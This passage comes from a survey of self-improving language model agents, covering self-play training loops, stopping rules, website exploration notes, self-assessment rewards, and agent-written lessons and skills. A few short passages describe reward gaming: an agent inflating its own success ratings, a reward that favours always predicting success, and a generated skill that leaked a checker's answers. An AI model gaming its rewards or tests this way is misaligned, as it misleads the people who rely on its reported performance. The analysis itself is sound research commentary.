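The reward's weakness is that it measures agreement, not correctness. Answers may split because a question is hard or because it is ambiguous. The reward also steers the proposer towards questions on which the vote is least reliable. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* (2025), the share of R-Zero's majority labels that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

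Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, replaced the vote. Their proposer uses a search engine to read Wikipedia, then writes a question together with an answer that the passages support. The solver must find that answer by searching. If $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts succeed, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n-k}{n-1} & 0 < k < n \\[2mm] 0 & k = 0 \text{ or } k = n, \end{cases}$$

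plus a small reward for correct formatting. With five attempts, a question earns most when exactly one succeeds. A question that defeats every attempt earns nothing for difficulty, which discourages impossible questions but does not remove all the wrong answers.

Training the proposer takes a lot of compute because a second agent has to attempt every question several times. Ordinary GRPO, with four candidate questions and four attempts at each, would take 20 runs for every starting prompt. Dr. Zero takes six, because it writes one question per prompt and compares its reward with those of other questions that need the same number of linked facts.

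| Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Search-R1, trained on human questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 | 0.384 |

The scores are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven test sets. Self-play nearly matched training on human questions, a strong result for a multi-step agent. But most of the gain came in the first 50 or so training steps, and Yue and colleagues report that rounds after the third added little or nothing. The 7B model's headline score comes from round 2, so someone had to choose when to stop training.

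### Repeated questions and long runs

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, continued R-Zero for five rounds. The table gives average scores in mathematics.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

By round 5, the 4B model had lost almost all its gains. Li and colleagues attribute this to repetition. When GPT-4o compared each new R-Zero question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, it judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% later. R-Zero's repetition penalty misses these duplicates because it applies only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat an old question in a later round. The penalty is also based on wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts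 as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations.

R-Diverse addresses both. A coding model translates each question into a short program with the story removed, and a second model turns the program into a list of numbers for comparison. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any earlier question, or to the earlier questions on average. The solver also reviews some old questions in each round. The duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%. The 4B model's final score was 52.6 with the full method, 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

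To check that the proposer's questions were getting harder, Li and colleagues took 200 from each round and had GPT-4o supply the reference answers. The untrained model solved 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39.0% of the fifth's, so the questions had become harder. The final solver had learned to answer more of both sets, solving 60.5% and 50.5%.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the longest runs, 15 rounds of R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems.

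| Round | Accuracy of one attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The scoring accepts only exact matches, so these figures are not comparable with the averages above. The second column of scores matters most for continued improvement. The model lost the ability to solve a fifth of all the problems, even with eight tries. If it had merely become more consistent, it would still have solved about as many problems at least once.

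Wang, Li and colleagues ran six loops for 15 rounds, including R-Diverse as a baseline, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. So although R-Diverse improved steadily over five rounds, it seems to peak later rather than avoid the decline.

### Learnable information gain

Accuracy on labelled problems shows a decline only after it has begun. Wang, Li and colleagues looked for an earlier sign in the practice data itself. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text. If $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D)$ is its average loss per token on data $D$, the learnable information gain of round $t$ is

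$$C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the small model matches the old distribution $P_{t-1}$ exactly. Its loss on the new data is then the new data's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two distributions, and its loss on the old data is the old entropy. Subtracting gives

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1}).$$

The paper describes a gain of zero as two rounds with identical content, but the formula allows another case. If last round's questions were half algebra and half geometry, and this round's are nine-tenths algebra, the divergence is 0.37 and the entropy falls by 0.37. The questions have changed, but the gain is zero because they have only narrowed. Either case is a reason to stop. A high gain is harder to interpret, since the small model would also predict nonsense badly. The measure detects novelty but doesn't check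 whether the new material is learnable.

The gain was still useful as an early warning that accuracy was about to peak. In the 15-round run, it reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak. Four other signals, including the variety of the wording and the spread of the rewards, gave no clear warning. Across the six loops, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within 0.8 points of the best checkpoint chosen using the test answers. The rule works without the small labelled set that Shafayat and colleagues needed to choose a stopping point.

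The full method, ATRI, also gives extra weight to novel questions and answers. On the 4B model, it averaged 53.6 in mathematics, compared with 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 50.2 with neither, so most of the gain came from the stopping rule. Adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures raised the score to 55.7.

Liu, Qi and colleagues measure something different, the amount of reusable structure in a single round's data. They imagine the model $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, counting both the model and the data's remaining unpredictability:

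$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The size of that best model, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, and the second term measures what still looks random. The search is limited to models within a fixed budget of parameters and computation, so data that looks structured to a strong solver can look random to a weak one. A list of random digits has almost no epiplexity because no model can compress it. To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a model on the data and add up how much its loss on each token falls between first reading that token and the end of training.

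Their test case was a self-play loop for code. From a short program, the proposer can make a deduction task (predict the output), an abduction task (find an input that gives this output) or an induction task (write the program from examples). In an induction task with the pairs 1→3, 2→5 and 3→7, the solver has to discover "double it and add one", while the proposer only has to run the program. Induction tasks contained far more learnable structure than the other two kinds. But over rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks narrowed to a few patterns.

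The two measures can diverge. If a proposer wrote equally rich but familiar questions every round, epiplexity would stay level while the gain between rounds fell to zero. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that a loop needs a proposer and verifier that keep up with the solver, a model whose capacity grows, and outside information that the system seeks for itself. They support the diagnosis with small experiments but do not test this combination. They caution that epiplexity is a new measure and that learnable structure is not always useful for a task.

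### How far a little human data helps

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tested R-Few, a method that uses a modest amount of outside information. It draws on roughly 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, which are 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The proposer sees up to five of them in its prompt when it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and invented questions, keeping those it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time.

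| Training | 4B average | 8B average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, the 8B model did slightly better than a model trained on all of it, while the 4B model stayed 3.6 points behind. The examples also kept R-Few's questions steady in length and variety. R-Zero's questions lost variety in the first 50 steps, then seemed to regain it only because they had become much longer and so contained more word pairs.

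Yu, Liang and colleagues did not train a model on the 11,600 examples alone, so we cannot tell from the table how much self-play adds to them. They also trained their solver for only 100 steps, too few to tell whether human examples prevent a decline or postpone it.

The proposer may not need training. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps it frozen. The proposer writes tasks and varies them, the solver's results determine each task's score, and a selection rule favours tasks with high scores. This method performed about as well as R-Zero in less than half the training time. In R-Few, however, leaving the proposer untrained did more harm than removing either of two other components. The two results are compatible if the tasks need to follow the solver's progress, through either training or selection.

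### Exploring before there is a task

Self-play changes the model's weights and needs a training run for every round. In the Tencent study *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues looked for an agent that could adapt to a new website without training or rewards. They call much current work on self-evolving agents "largely an illusion" because the agents stop evolving when people withdraw the rewards and instructions.

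Their agent works in two phases. It first explores a website with no question in mind and writes notes, called world knowledge, in a text document. Later, when a user asks something, the document goes into its context. Training rewards the notes by how much they help:

$$R(K) = \text{Success}(\text{tasks} \mid K) - \text{Success}(\text{tasks} \mid \text{no notes}).$$

If an agent correctly answers 6 of 30 questions about a site without notes and 12 with them, the notes score 0.20. If the notes distract the agent and it correctly answers only 5, they score about −0.03. Computing this score requires labelled questions, and the researchers prepared 600 across 20 websites.

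Training had two stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored each training site three times. The researchers kept the run whose notes helped an untrained Qwen3-30B most, and fine-tuned the model on it. These runs averaged 375 steps of about 3,300 tokens each. In the second stage, which the researchers ran twice, the fine-tuned model explored the sites itself and trained on its highest-reward runs. This is rejection sampling. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't require calculating the reward, which takes a lot of compute, during every update.

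The agent received no rewards at test time. The 1,427 questions came from subsets of the benchmarks WebWalker (40 sites) and WebVoyager (four sites), and excluded any that the models could answer from memory.

| Notes in context | Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | Seed-36B, WebWalker | Seed-36B, WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 22.04% | 41.08% | 16.26% | 39.93% |
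| From the untrained model | 19.50% | 40.76% | 16.65% | 36.72% |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.85% | 55.92% | 31.33% | 56.82% |
| Own notes, after fine-tuning | 38.17% | 51.50% | 28.57% | 56.00% |
| Own notes, after rejection sampling | 40.91% | 57.44% | 37.50% | 56.79% |

Asking an untrained model to explore did not help, and it lowered the score in three of the four columns. The models had to learn to explore usefully. For Qwen3-30B on WebWalker, imitating Gemini's runs accounted for 16.1 of the 18.9 points gained. Rejection sampling mattered more for Seed-36B on the same benchmark, adding 8.9 points.

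One question was how many days separated two announcements on the website of a 2024 conference. Without notes, Qwen3-30B found one date, guessed the other from "historical patterns" and answered 190. With notes, it already had the first date, identified the second as missing, looked for it and correctly answered 96.

### Where the gain comes from

The table does not give the dependence gap for the notes, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not score the trained model without them. The 22.04% is the original model's score and the 40.91% is the trained model's. Fine-tuning on hundreds of steps of web browsing might have improved the model's answers even with an empty context.

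After imitating Gemini, Qwen3-30B with its own notes scored 8.3 points higher on WebWalker than the untrained Qwen3-30B with Gemini's notes. Since a student seldom writes better notes than its teacher, this hints that the model may have become better at using notes. In the other three columns, though, the trained model with its own notes did worse than the untrained model with Gemini's.

The researchers gave Seed-36B's notes to models that had received none of this training, which provides a partial control. Qwen3-14B gained 18.3 points on two kinds of website, and Kimi-K2-Turbo gained 21.0. Only the notes can explain these gains, which are close to the 21.2 points that Seed-36B gained on WebWalker, so the notes probably account for most of its improvement. Testing the trained model without notes and the original model with the trained model's notes would settle the question.

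The notes also cut the average number of steps per question from 24.3 to 20.1. If the trained model explores for as long as Gemini did, it would have to answer about 90 questions about a site to save as many steps as it spent exploring. For a site that gets fewer questions, exploring is worthwhile only if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra steps.

### How much the agent decides

Zhang, Ma and colleagues give their agent much less freedom than they suggest when they describe its exploration as free of workflows and say that it "defines its own path of discovery". Before the agent starts, software maps the site, groups pages by address and scores each page as 0.7 times the number of links into it plus 0.3 times the number of links out. They added this step because exploring from the homepage alone took too long and gave unstable results.

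The prompt then requires the trained agent to count the pages, divide a fixed length of notes among the groups, visit the groups one at a time and adjust the total at the end, in that order. On sites with up to 250 pages, the agent must cover every page. On larger sites, it selects at most 10 or 20 pages from each group, ranked by score. The agent mostly decides what to write about each page and, on large sites, has some choice of pages. In the harness ladder's terms, the state and workflow supports are still in place. Nobody has tested the trained agent without the site map.

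The improvement is also split between the weights, which hold the skill of exploring, and the document, which holds everything the agent has learned about a particular site.

The study therefore shows that an agent can keep a trained ability to learn after its rewards are gone. It does not show that the agent keeps improving, because the agent explores each site once and then stops. The notation allows the agent to revise old notes, but the experiments do not test this. Longer notes soon stopped helping. On game websites, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 39.7% when the limit on note length doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but was only 40.7% at 64,000. The second round of rejection sampling also added little, and some scores fell slightly.

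Using the same method, a repository agent would read a new project in advance and write a guide to it. Its training rewards would be based on questions about other projects. This approach suits a stable codebase that people ask about often.

### RetroAgent and the standard of intrinsic metacognition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, leave the tasks and outside rewards in place and let the agent add a judgement of its own. After each attempt, the agent estimates what fraction of the task's parts it completed, $\phi$. It earns extra reward only if that estimate exceeds $\Phi$, the best average success rate so far on the same task:

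$$R_{\text{own}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi).$$

Suppose the best group of attempts at a shopping task succeeded 25% of the time. If another attempt finds the right product but fails to buy it, and the agent rates that attempt at 0.6, it earns an extra 0.35 (0.6 − 0.25). Once the best group's success rate reaches 75%, the same attempt earns nothing extra. The agent also writes lessons from its attempts and retrieves them for similar tasks.

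The method beat GRPO by 18.3 points on ALFWorld, 15.4 on WebShop, 27.1 on the puzzle game Sokoban and 8.9 on MineSweeper. These gains depend on outside feedback. The environment's reward still drives training, and the measured success rate constrains the agent's estimates. Without that rate, $\Phi$ would stay at zero and the agent could raise its reward by rating every attempt highly.

One version also trains the agent to predict whether it succeeded. It multiplies the reward for a correct prediction by the environment's reward for that attempt. If a failed attempt earns zero from the environment, correctly predicting failure also earns zero, so the best policy would be to predict success every time.

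Liu and van der Schaar set a standard, intrinsic metacognitive learning, that none of these systems meets. The agent itself should assess what it can do, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether its learning method is working so that it can change the method.

| System | Who assesses ability | Who decides what to learn | Who can change the way of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Software, from the solver's agreement | The proposer, under a fixed reward | People |
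| Dr. Zero | Software, from the solver's success | The proposer, with a preset mix of simple and complex questions | People |
| Tencent's explorer | Nobody at deployment | The agent, within a prepared map and order of work | People |
| RetroAgent | The agent, checked against outside results | People, who supply the tasks | People |

The last column explains much of the stalling. R-Zero's proposer adapts the difficulty of its questions in every round, but no part of the loop checks whether another round is worthwhile, so training continues from round 4 to round 15 while accuracy falls by a third. ATRI's stopping rule adds this check, but people designed the rule and chose its threshold. It can only stop the loop or, if they allow it, bring in outside data.

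## Skills and memories that the agent writes for itself

RetroAgent and the website explorer both write lessons or notes that they use later. These can replace guidance that people would otherwise write, but they may go into memory without anyone checking them.

### How a wrong lesson gathers support

Suppose the repository agent answers a question about a network timeout and then writes itself a lesson that this project sets all its timeouts in one configuration file. The lesson is wrong, because the database client sets its own timeout in code. A week later, a user asks about the database timeout. The memory system retrieves the lesson, and the agent opens only the configuration file and reports the general value. The user doesn't notice the mistake, so the memory system stores the run as a success. After several runs like this, the agent summarises them in a new lesson that the configuration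 file is enough for timeout questions. All the runs agree with the new lesson, but only because the old one led the agent to check nothing but that file.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes reusing an error from reproducing it. An agent reuses an error when it retrieves a faulty lesson and follows it, and reproduces the error when it writes it into a new lesson based on runs that the old lesson shaped. Deleting the old lesson stops its reuse but leaves those runs in memory, along with any lessons the agent has drawn from them.

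They write the chance that one round of lesson-writing reproduces and stores an error as

$$\Pr(\text{reproduced and stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

$q$ is the chance that the runs being summarised include one made with a faulty lesson in context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. With $q = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.9$, 18% of rounds would add a faulty lesson with a faulty ancestor. A designer can lower $q$ by leaving out runs that a suspect lesson influenced, or lower $\eta$ by testing lessons before storing them. The formula covers a single round and doesn't imply that errors must multiply.

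### Storing lessons or discarding them

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's own remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar runs. It then either reads them as they are or turns them into temporary guidance: actions to imitate, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. It deletes the guidance when the task ends. To choose among these four modes, software looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and picks the mode $\mu$ with the highest value of

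$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}},$$

where $\hat{r}(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, $N$ is the number of tasks retrieved and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used that mode. The second term favours modes with little evidence so far. The reward is the task's outcome minus a small charge for the extra model call that writes the guidance.

The study tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen.

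| What the agent keeps | Average success over the nine settings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons helped by about 8 points over no memory. Stored runs helped more, and adding lessons to the runs lowered the average by 4 points. In a closer comparison, the agents wrote guidance in the same way and either stored it for later tasks or discarded it.

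| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the guidance cancelled nearly all the benefit of memory for the weaker model. The stronger model lost only 3 to 7 points.

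Reuse alone could explain these losses, and the evidence that harmful lessons lead to new harmful ones is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than those without one, by up to 55 points. But an agent may retrieve both an old lesson and one derived from it mainly on hard tasks, which would make both look harmful. The paper presents this pattern as an association and gives no group sizes.

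Two controlled tests measured the effect of the stored text. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of skills, one correct and one with a wrong rule, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the wrong ones, which is about one task fewer than with no skills. In the second, GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson before it entered memory on WebShop. Screening raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only lessons. But when the researchers added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Plausible general lessons can evidently interfere with advice written for the task at hand.

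Neither test checks whether an error in an old lesson carries over into new ones. An evaluator could test this by planting a wrong lesson, deleting it after a few runs, and checking whether the same error appears in the lessons the agent writes next.

### When one session writes skills for another

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write skills as useful as those people prepare. The benchmark has 87 tasks from specialised fields such as hydrology, company filings and factory scheduling, and a program checks each result. In the self-generated condition, a creator session reads the task, inspects the files and writes one or more skills, but is instructed not to solve the task. A fresh solver session then attempts the task with those skills, without seeing the creator's reasoning.

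| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-generated skills left the agents 8.1 to 11.5 points below their scores with no skills, while curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8.

Li, Chen and colleagues read a dozen runs to find out why. On a task that required the mass of a scanned object, the creator wrote, as a "critical gotcha", that the file's coordinates were in millimetres. It also supplied a script that applied the conversion. Both solver runs used the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example now looks less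 like an error. In another run, the creator produced a correct 3D file in a temporary folder but, following its instructions, did not submit it. The run ended before the solver produced anything.

The most common problem was that solvers never opened or mentioned the generated skills, which happened in 10 of the 12 audited runs with the Codex and Gemini CLI agents. This makes the drop of more than 11 points with those agents hard to explain, because skills that a solver never reads cannot mislead it. Missing runs could account for at most 1 point of the drop with Codex and 3 with Gemini CLI. The audit concentrated on tasks with extreme results, so solvers may have read the skills more often on other tasks. The results are strong evidence that these agents could not replace curated skills with their own, but weaker evidence that writing skills does harm.

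The first version of *SkillsBench*, dated February 2026, reported a much smaller loss, −1.3 points. In that test, a single session wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task itself. The figure averages five agents with older models, from −5.6 for GPT-5.2 to +1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Surveys that drew on that version still cite it. For example, *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent skills, uses it as evidence that models write incorrect or overly specific rules. The figure is correct for the older test, but the procedure, models and task set have all changed, so the difference between the two versions doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

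### Where generated skills do better

Other studies had better results with skills that agents wrote or revised themselves. PATS, for example, did better starting from an empty library than from a ready-made one. *SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to review each finished run and then add a skill, revise one or leave the library alone. The model completed 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.9% and 72.7% for SkillRL, in which a stronger model maintains the library. On questions answered with a search engine, its lead was only 0.9 points. SkillMaster also started with a lightly edited copy of SkillRL's library, so its scores show that a model can improve existing skills, but not that it can write a whole library from scratch.

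The skills in these studies draw on experience that the *SkillsBench* skills lacked. The *SkillsBench* creator had only a task description and some files, and it wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task. PATS and SkillMaster revise their skills after attempts with known outcomes. SkillMaster also tests each change during training, whereas the *SkillsBench* solver received the creator's skills untested.

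The type of knowledge matters too. An agent in ALFWorld can discover in a few attempts that it must pick up an egg before heating it. In one *SkillsBench* task, the agent had to identify flood risk with the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard method. Agents passed 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% of the time with a curated skill that named the method, which most would be unlikely to find by trial and error. The ready-made ALFWorld libraries also came from language models instead of human experts, so they were easier to beat. These conditions vary together across the studies, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes.

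A generated skill can also look better than it is when its creator knows the environment too well. On one web-development task, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The creator had written the generated skill inside the environment where the checker would later run. The skill named the exact components at fault and listed every label the checker would look for, so it gave away the answers to that task and would be little use on another.

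### Why automatic revisions stop helping

Some agents also revise the memory system itself, including its prompts, retrieval settings or code. In each round, a model tests the current version on a set of questions, diagnoses the failures and proposes a change, and software keeps the change if the score rises. Such systems usually improve for a few rounds and then level off. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the result of every question in every version of four such systems and found problems at each step.

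The evaluation is unstable. On retesting an unchanged version, between 2% and 11% of the answers switched between right and wrong, depending on the system. At least half of the accepted improvements were no larger than this noise, and for one system, MemPro, 22 of 23 were no larger. Most of the variation came from generating the answers again, since judging the same answers twice changed only 0.4% of MemPro's results. Many of the reported failures were also poor targets for repair. Of the 117 failures that MemPro's model received on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, 31% turned correct on a second try, 34% stayed wrong even when the answering model had the relevant passages, and only 34% came from a fault in the memory system.

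A good diagnosis makes a repair more likely to work, but the repair can still cause errors on other questions. In two of the systems, 17 of the 28 changes aimed at the main source of failures raised the score by more than noise, compared with one of the 42 other changes. Yet both groups of changes led to wrong answers on about 4% to 6% of the questions that had been answered correctly. A retrieval setting or a prompt affects every question, so a change that fixes one type of question also alters the text given to the model for others. Across three systems, the retrieved text had changed for 427 of the 499 questions that went from right to wrong.

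Fang and colleagues approximate the effect of one change on accuracy as

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx (1-p)\,\phi\,r - p\,h + \text{noise}.$$

Here $p$ is the current accuracy, $\phi$ is the share of failures that the change targets, $r$ is the share of those that it repairs, and $h$ is the share of correct answers that it breaks. Suppose accuracy is 60%, and a change targets 75% of the failures, repairs 40% of those and breaks 5% of the correct answers. It gains 12 points and loses 3. Later, accuracy is 75% and the largest remaining type of failure makes up only 30% of failures. A change that targets this type, with the same repair and break rates, gains 3 points and loses 3.75, so the system stops improving.

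In all 18 combinations of method and benchmark, later changes repaired fewer questions than earlier ones. In 16 of them, the later changes also broke at least as many questions as they repaired. Many of the late repairs weren't real improvements. Fang and colleagues tested MemPro's versions three times before and after each change, and only four of 98 late repairs went from wrong every time to right every time.

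They then added three mechanisms to MemPro. Verified feedback tests each version twice and retries its failures, so the model can tell steady failures from unstable ones. This raised the share of steady failures among the questions the model chose to work on from 69% to 90%. In a repair round, they show the model which questions its change fixed and which it broke, and ask it to narrow the change. Repair rounds cut stable losses per change from 2.5 to 1.4. Paired acceptance keeps a change only if its stable repairs outnumber its stable losses.

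| Experiment | Version of MemPro | Gain on new questions (points) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Original | 3.79 | 2.00 |
| Main | All three mechanisms | 3.50 | 0.29 |
| Repeat with five runs each | Original | 3.24 | 1.40 |
| Repeat with five runs each | Original, each version tested twice | 2.59 | 2.12 |
| Repeat with five runs each | All three mechanisms | 4.76 | 0.84 |

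The gains are measured against the starting version. The mechanisms made the results more consistent, but their average gains did not differ significantly from those of the original MemPro. In the main experiment, accuracy on the 154 development questions was 86.7% with the original and 92.3% with all three mechanisms, but there was no matching gain on new questions, so the extra improvement may have been specific to those 154. In a separate test with 308 development questions and repeated testing, the original MemPro gained nearly 6 points on new questions, so a team with more labelled questions should probably use them before adding more mechanisms.

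### Consolidating lessons

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, studied an agent that kept adding lessons from both successful and failed attempts without merging or removing any. Its performance rose at first but eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory. They attribute the decline to flawed lessons that the agent keeps retrieving, and to duplicate or conflicting lessons that make retrieval unreliable.

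Their method, Hippo, attempts each task several times with the same memory. A judge marks an attempt for review if it failed or if it succeeded through faulty reasoning. The model then compares the attempts. If most succeeded, it writes a caution based on the failed ones. If only a few succeeded, it looks for the decisions that set those apart. If every attempt succeeded for sound reasons, it leaves memory unchanged. Before storing a new lesson, the model compares it with similar ones in memory. It discards duplicates and replaces conflicting lessons with versions that state when each applies. For the repository agent, the timeout lesson might become two: look in the configuration file for general network timeouts, and in the client code for database timeouts.

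The table compares Hippo with ReasoningBank, a method that also learns from several attempts but adds new lessons without merging them.

| Model | WebArena: no memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo | SWE-bench Verified: no memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.4% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
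| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 76.5% |

Hippo improved scores by 7.0 to 8.7 points over no memory, and ReasoningBank by at most 1.5. The strongest model gained about as much as the weakest, so the benefit doesn't seem limited to agents that make many basic mistakes. Controls with plain retries or irrelevant text would help show how much of the gain comes from the lessons' content.

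Hippo's results seem to conflict with the case for discarding every lesson. In both studies, simply accumulating lessons worked badly, but neither tested its remedy against the other's. How a system maintains its lessons matters. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also tested AutoRefine, which periodically deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons used often enough to judge. Compared with simply storing lessons, AutoRefine did better in one of six settings with two models, equally well in another and worse in four. It also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so deletion may not be the cause of these differences.

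### Testing a lesson before storing it

A system can also refuse to store a lesson until it has passed a test. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each new lesson as a hypothesis that might be false. It has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check that result. The system applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks:

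| Set | Default number of tasks | What the lesson must do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks where it should help | 8 | Raise the average score by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation | 16 | Fail on no more than 5% |
| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Lower the average score by no more than 0.01 |

For the timeout lesson, the second set should include a question about the database client. The agent would answer it incorrectly, and the system could then narrow the lesson to network timeouts and test it again. If the narrower version also failed, the system would reject the lesson.

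In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on similar tasks to pass a check for improvement alone, but failed on 23% of the tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation. When Tang and colleagues removed those tasks from the gate, harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6% of those stored. Overall performance changed less, with success on WebArena falling from 39.8% to 37.4%.

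The second set in the default test has only 16 tasks. One failure would be 6.25%, so a lesson must pass all of them. But a lesson that truly fails 17% of the time would pass all 16 about once in 20 tries. Showing with 95% confidence that a lesson fails less than 5% of the time would take about 59 passes in a row. The test could also require 240 runs for one episode, with up to three proposed lessons and 40 tasks for each, run with and without the lesson. The system could reuse some of the runs without the lesson.

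The gate also depends on reliable outside feedback. When Tang and colleagues replaced executable checks with a language model judge, success on WebArena fell to 36.7%, slightly below the rate without the second set of tasks.

SkillMaster uses a similar test as a training signal, then removes it. For each proposed change to the library, the agent attempts four related tasks with the old library and four with the new one. A failure scores 0, and a success scores 1 plus the fraction of the step limit left unused. If $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change in score, $w$ the number of tasks that improved and $\ell$ the number that got worse, the reward is

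$$R = \bar{\delta} + 0.3\,\frac{w-\ell}{4}.$$

Suppose one task goes from failure to a success that uses 40% of the allowed steps, a second still succeeds and saves a further 20% of the steps, a third is unchanged, and a fourth takes 10% more steps. The score changes are +1.6, +0.2, 0 and −0.1. Their average is 0.425, and two improvements against one decline add 0.075, so the reward is 0.5. Reinforcement learning trains decisions to edit the library on this reward and actions on the ordinary task reward, and compares each reward only with others of its type.

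During training, the software keeps any change with a reward above zero. With only four tasks, an edit with no real effect could pass this test by luck, which is also why MemPro's recorded repairs were often noise. After training there is no such test, and every valid edit goes straight into the library. Yang, Piao and colleagues therefore obtained their high scores without it, which suggests that the model had learned to some extent which edits are worth keeping. The average scores don't show how much the edits made after training contributed.

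### Forgetting old tasks

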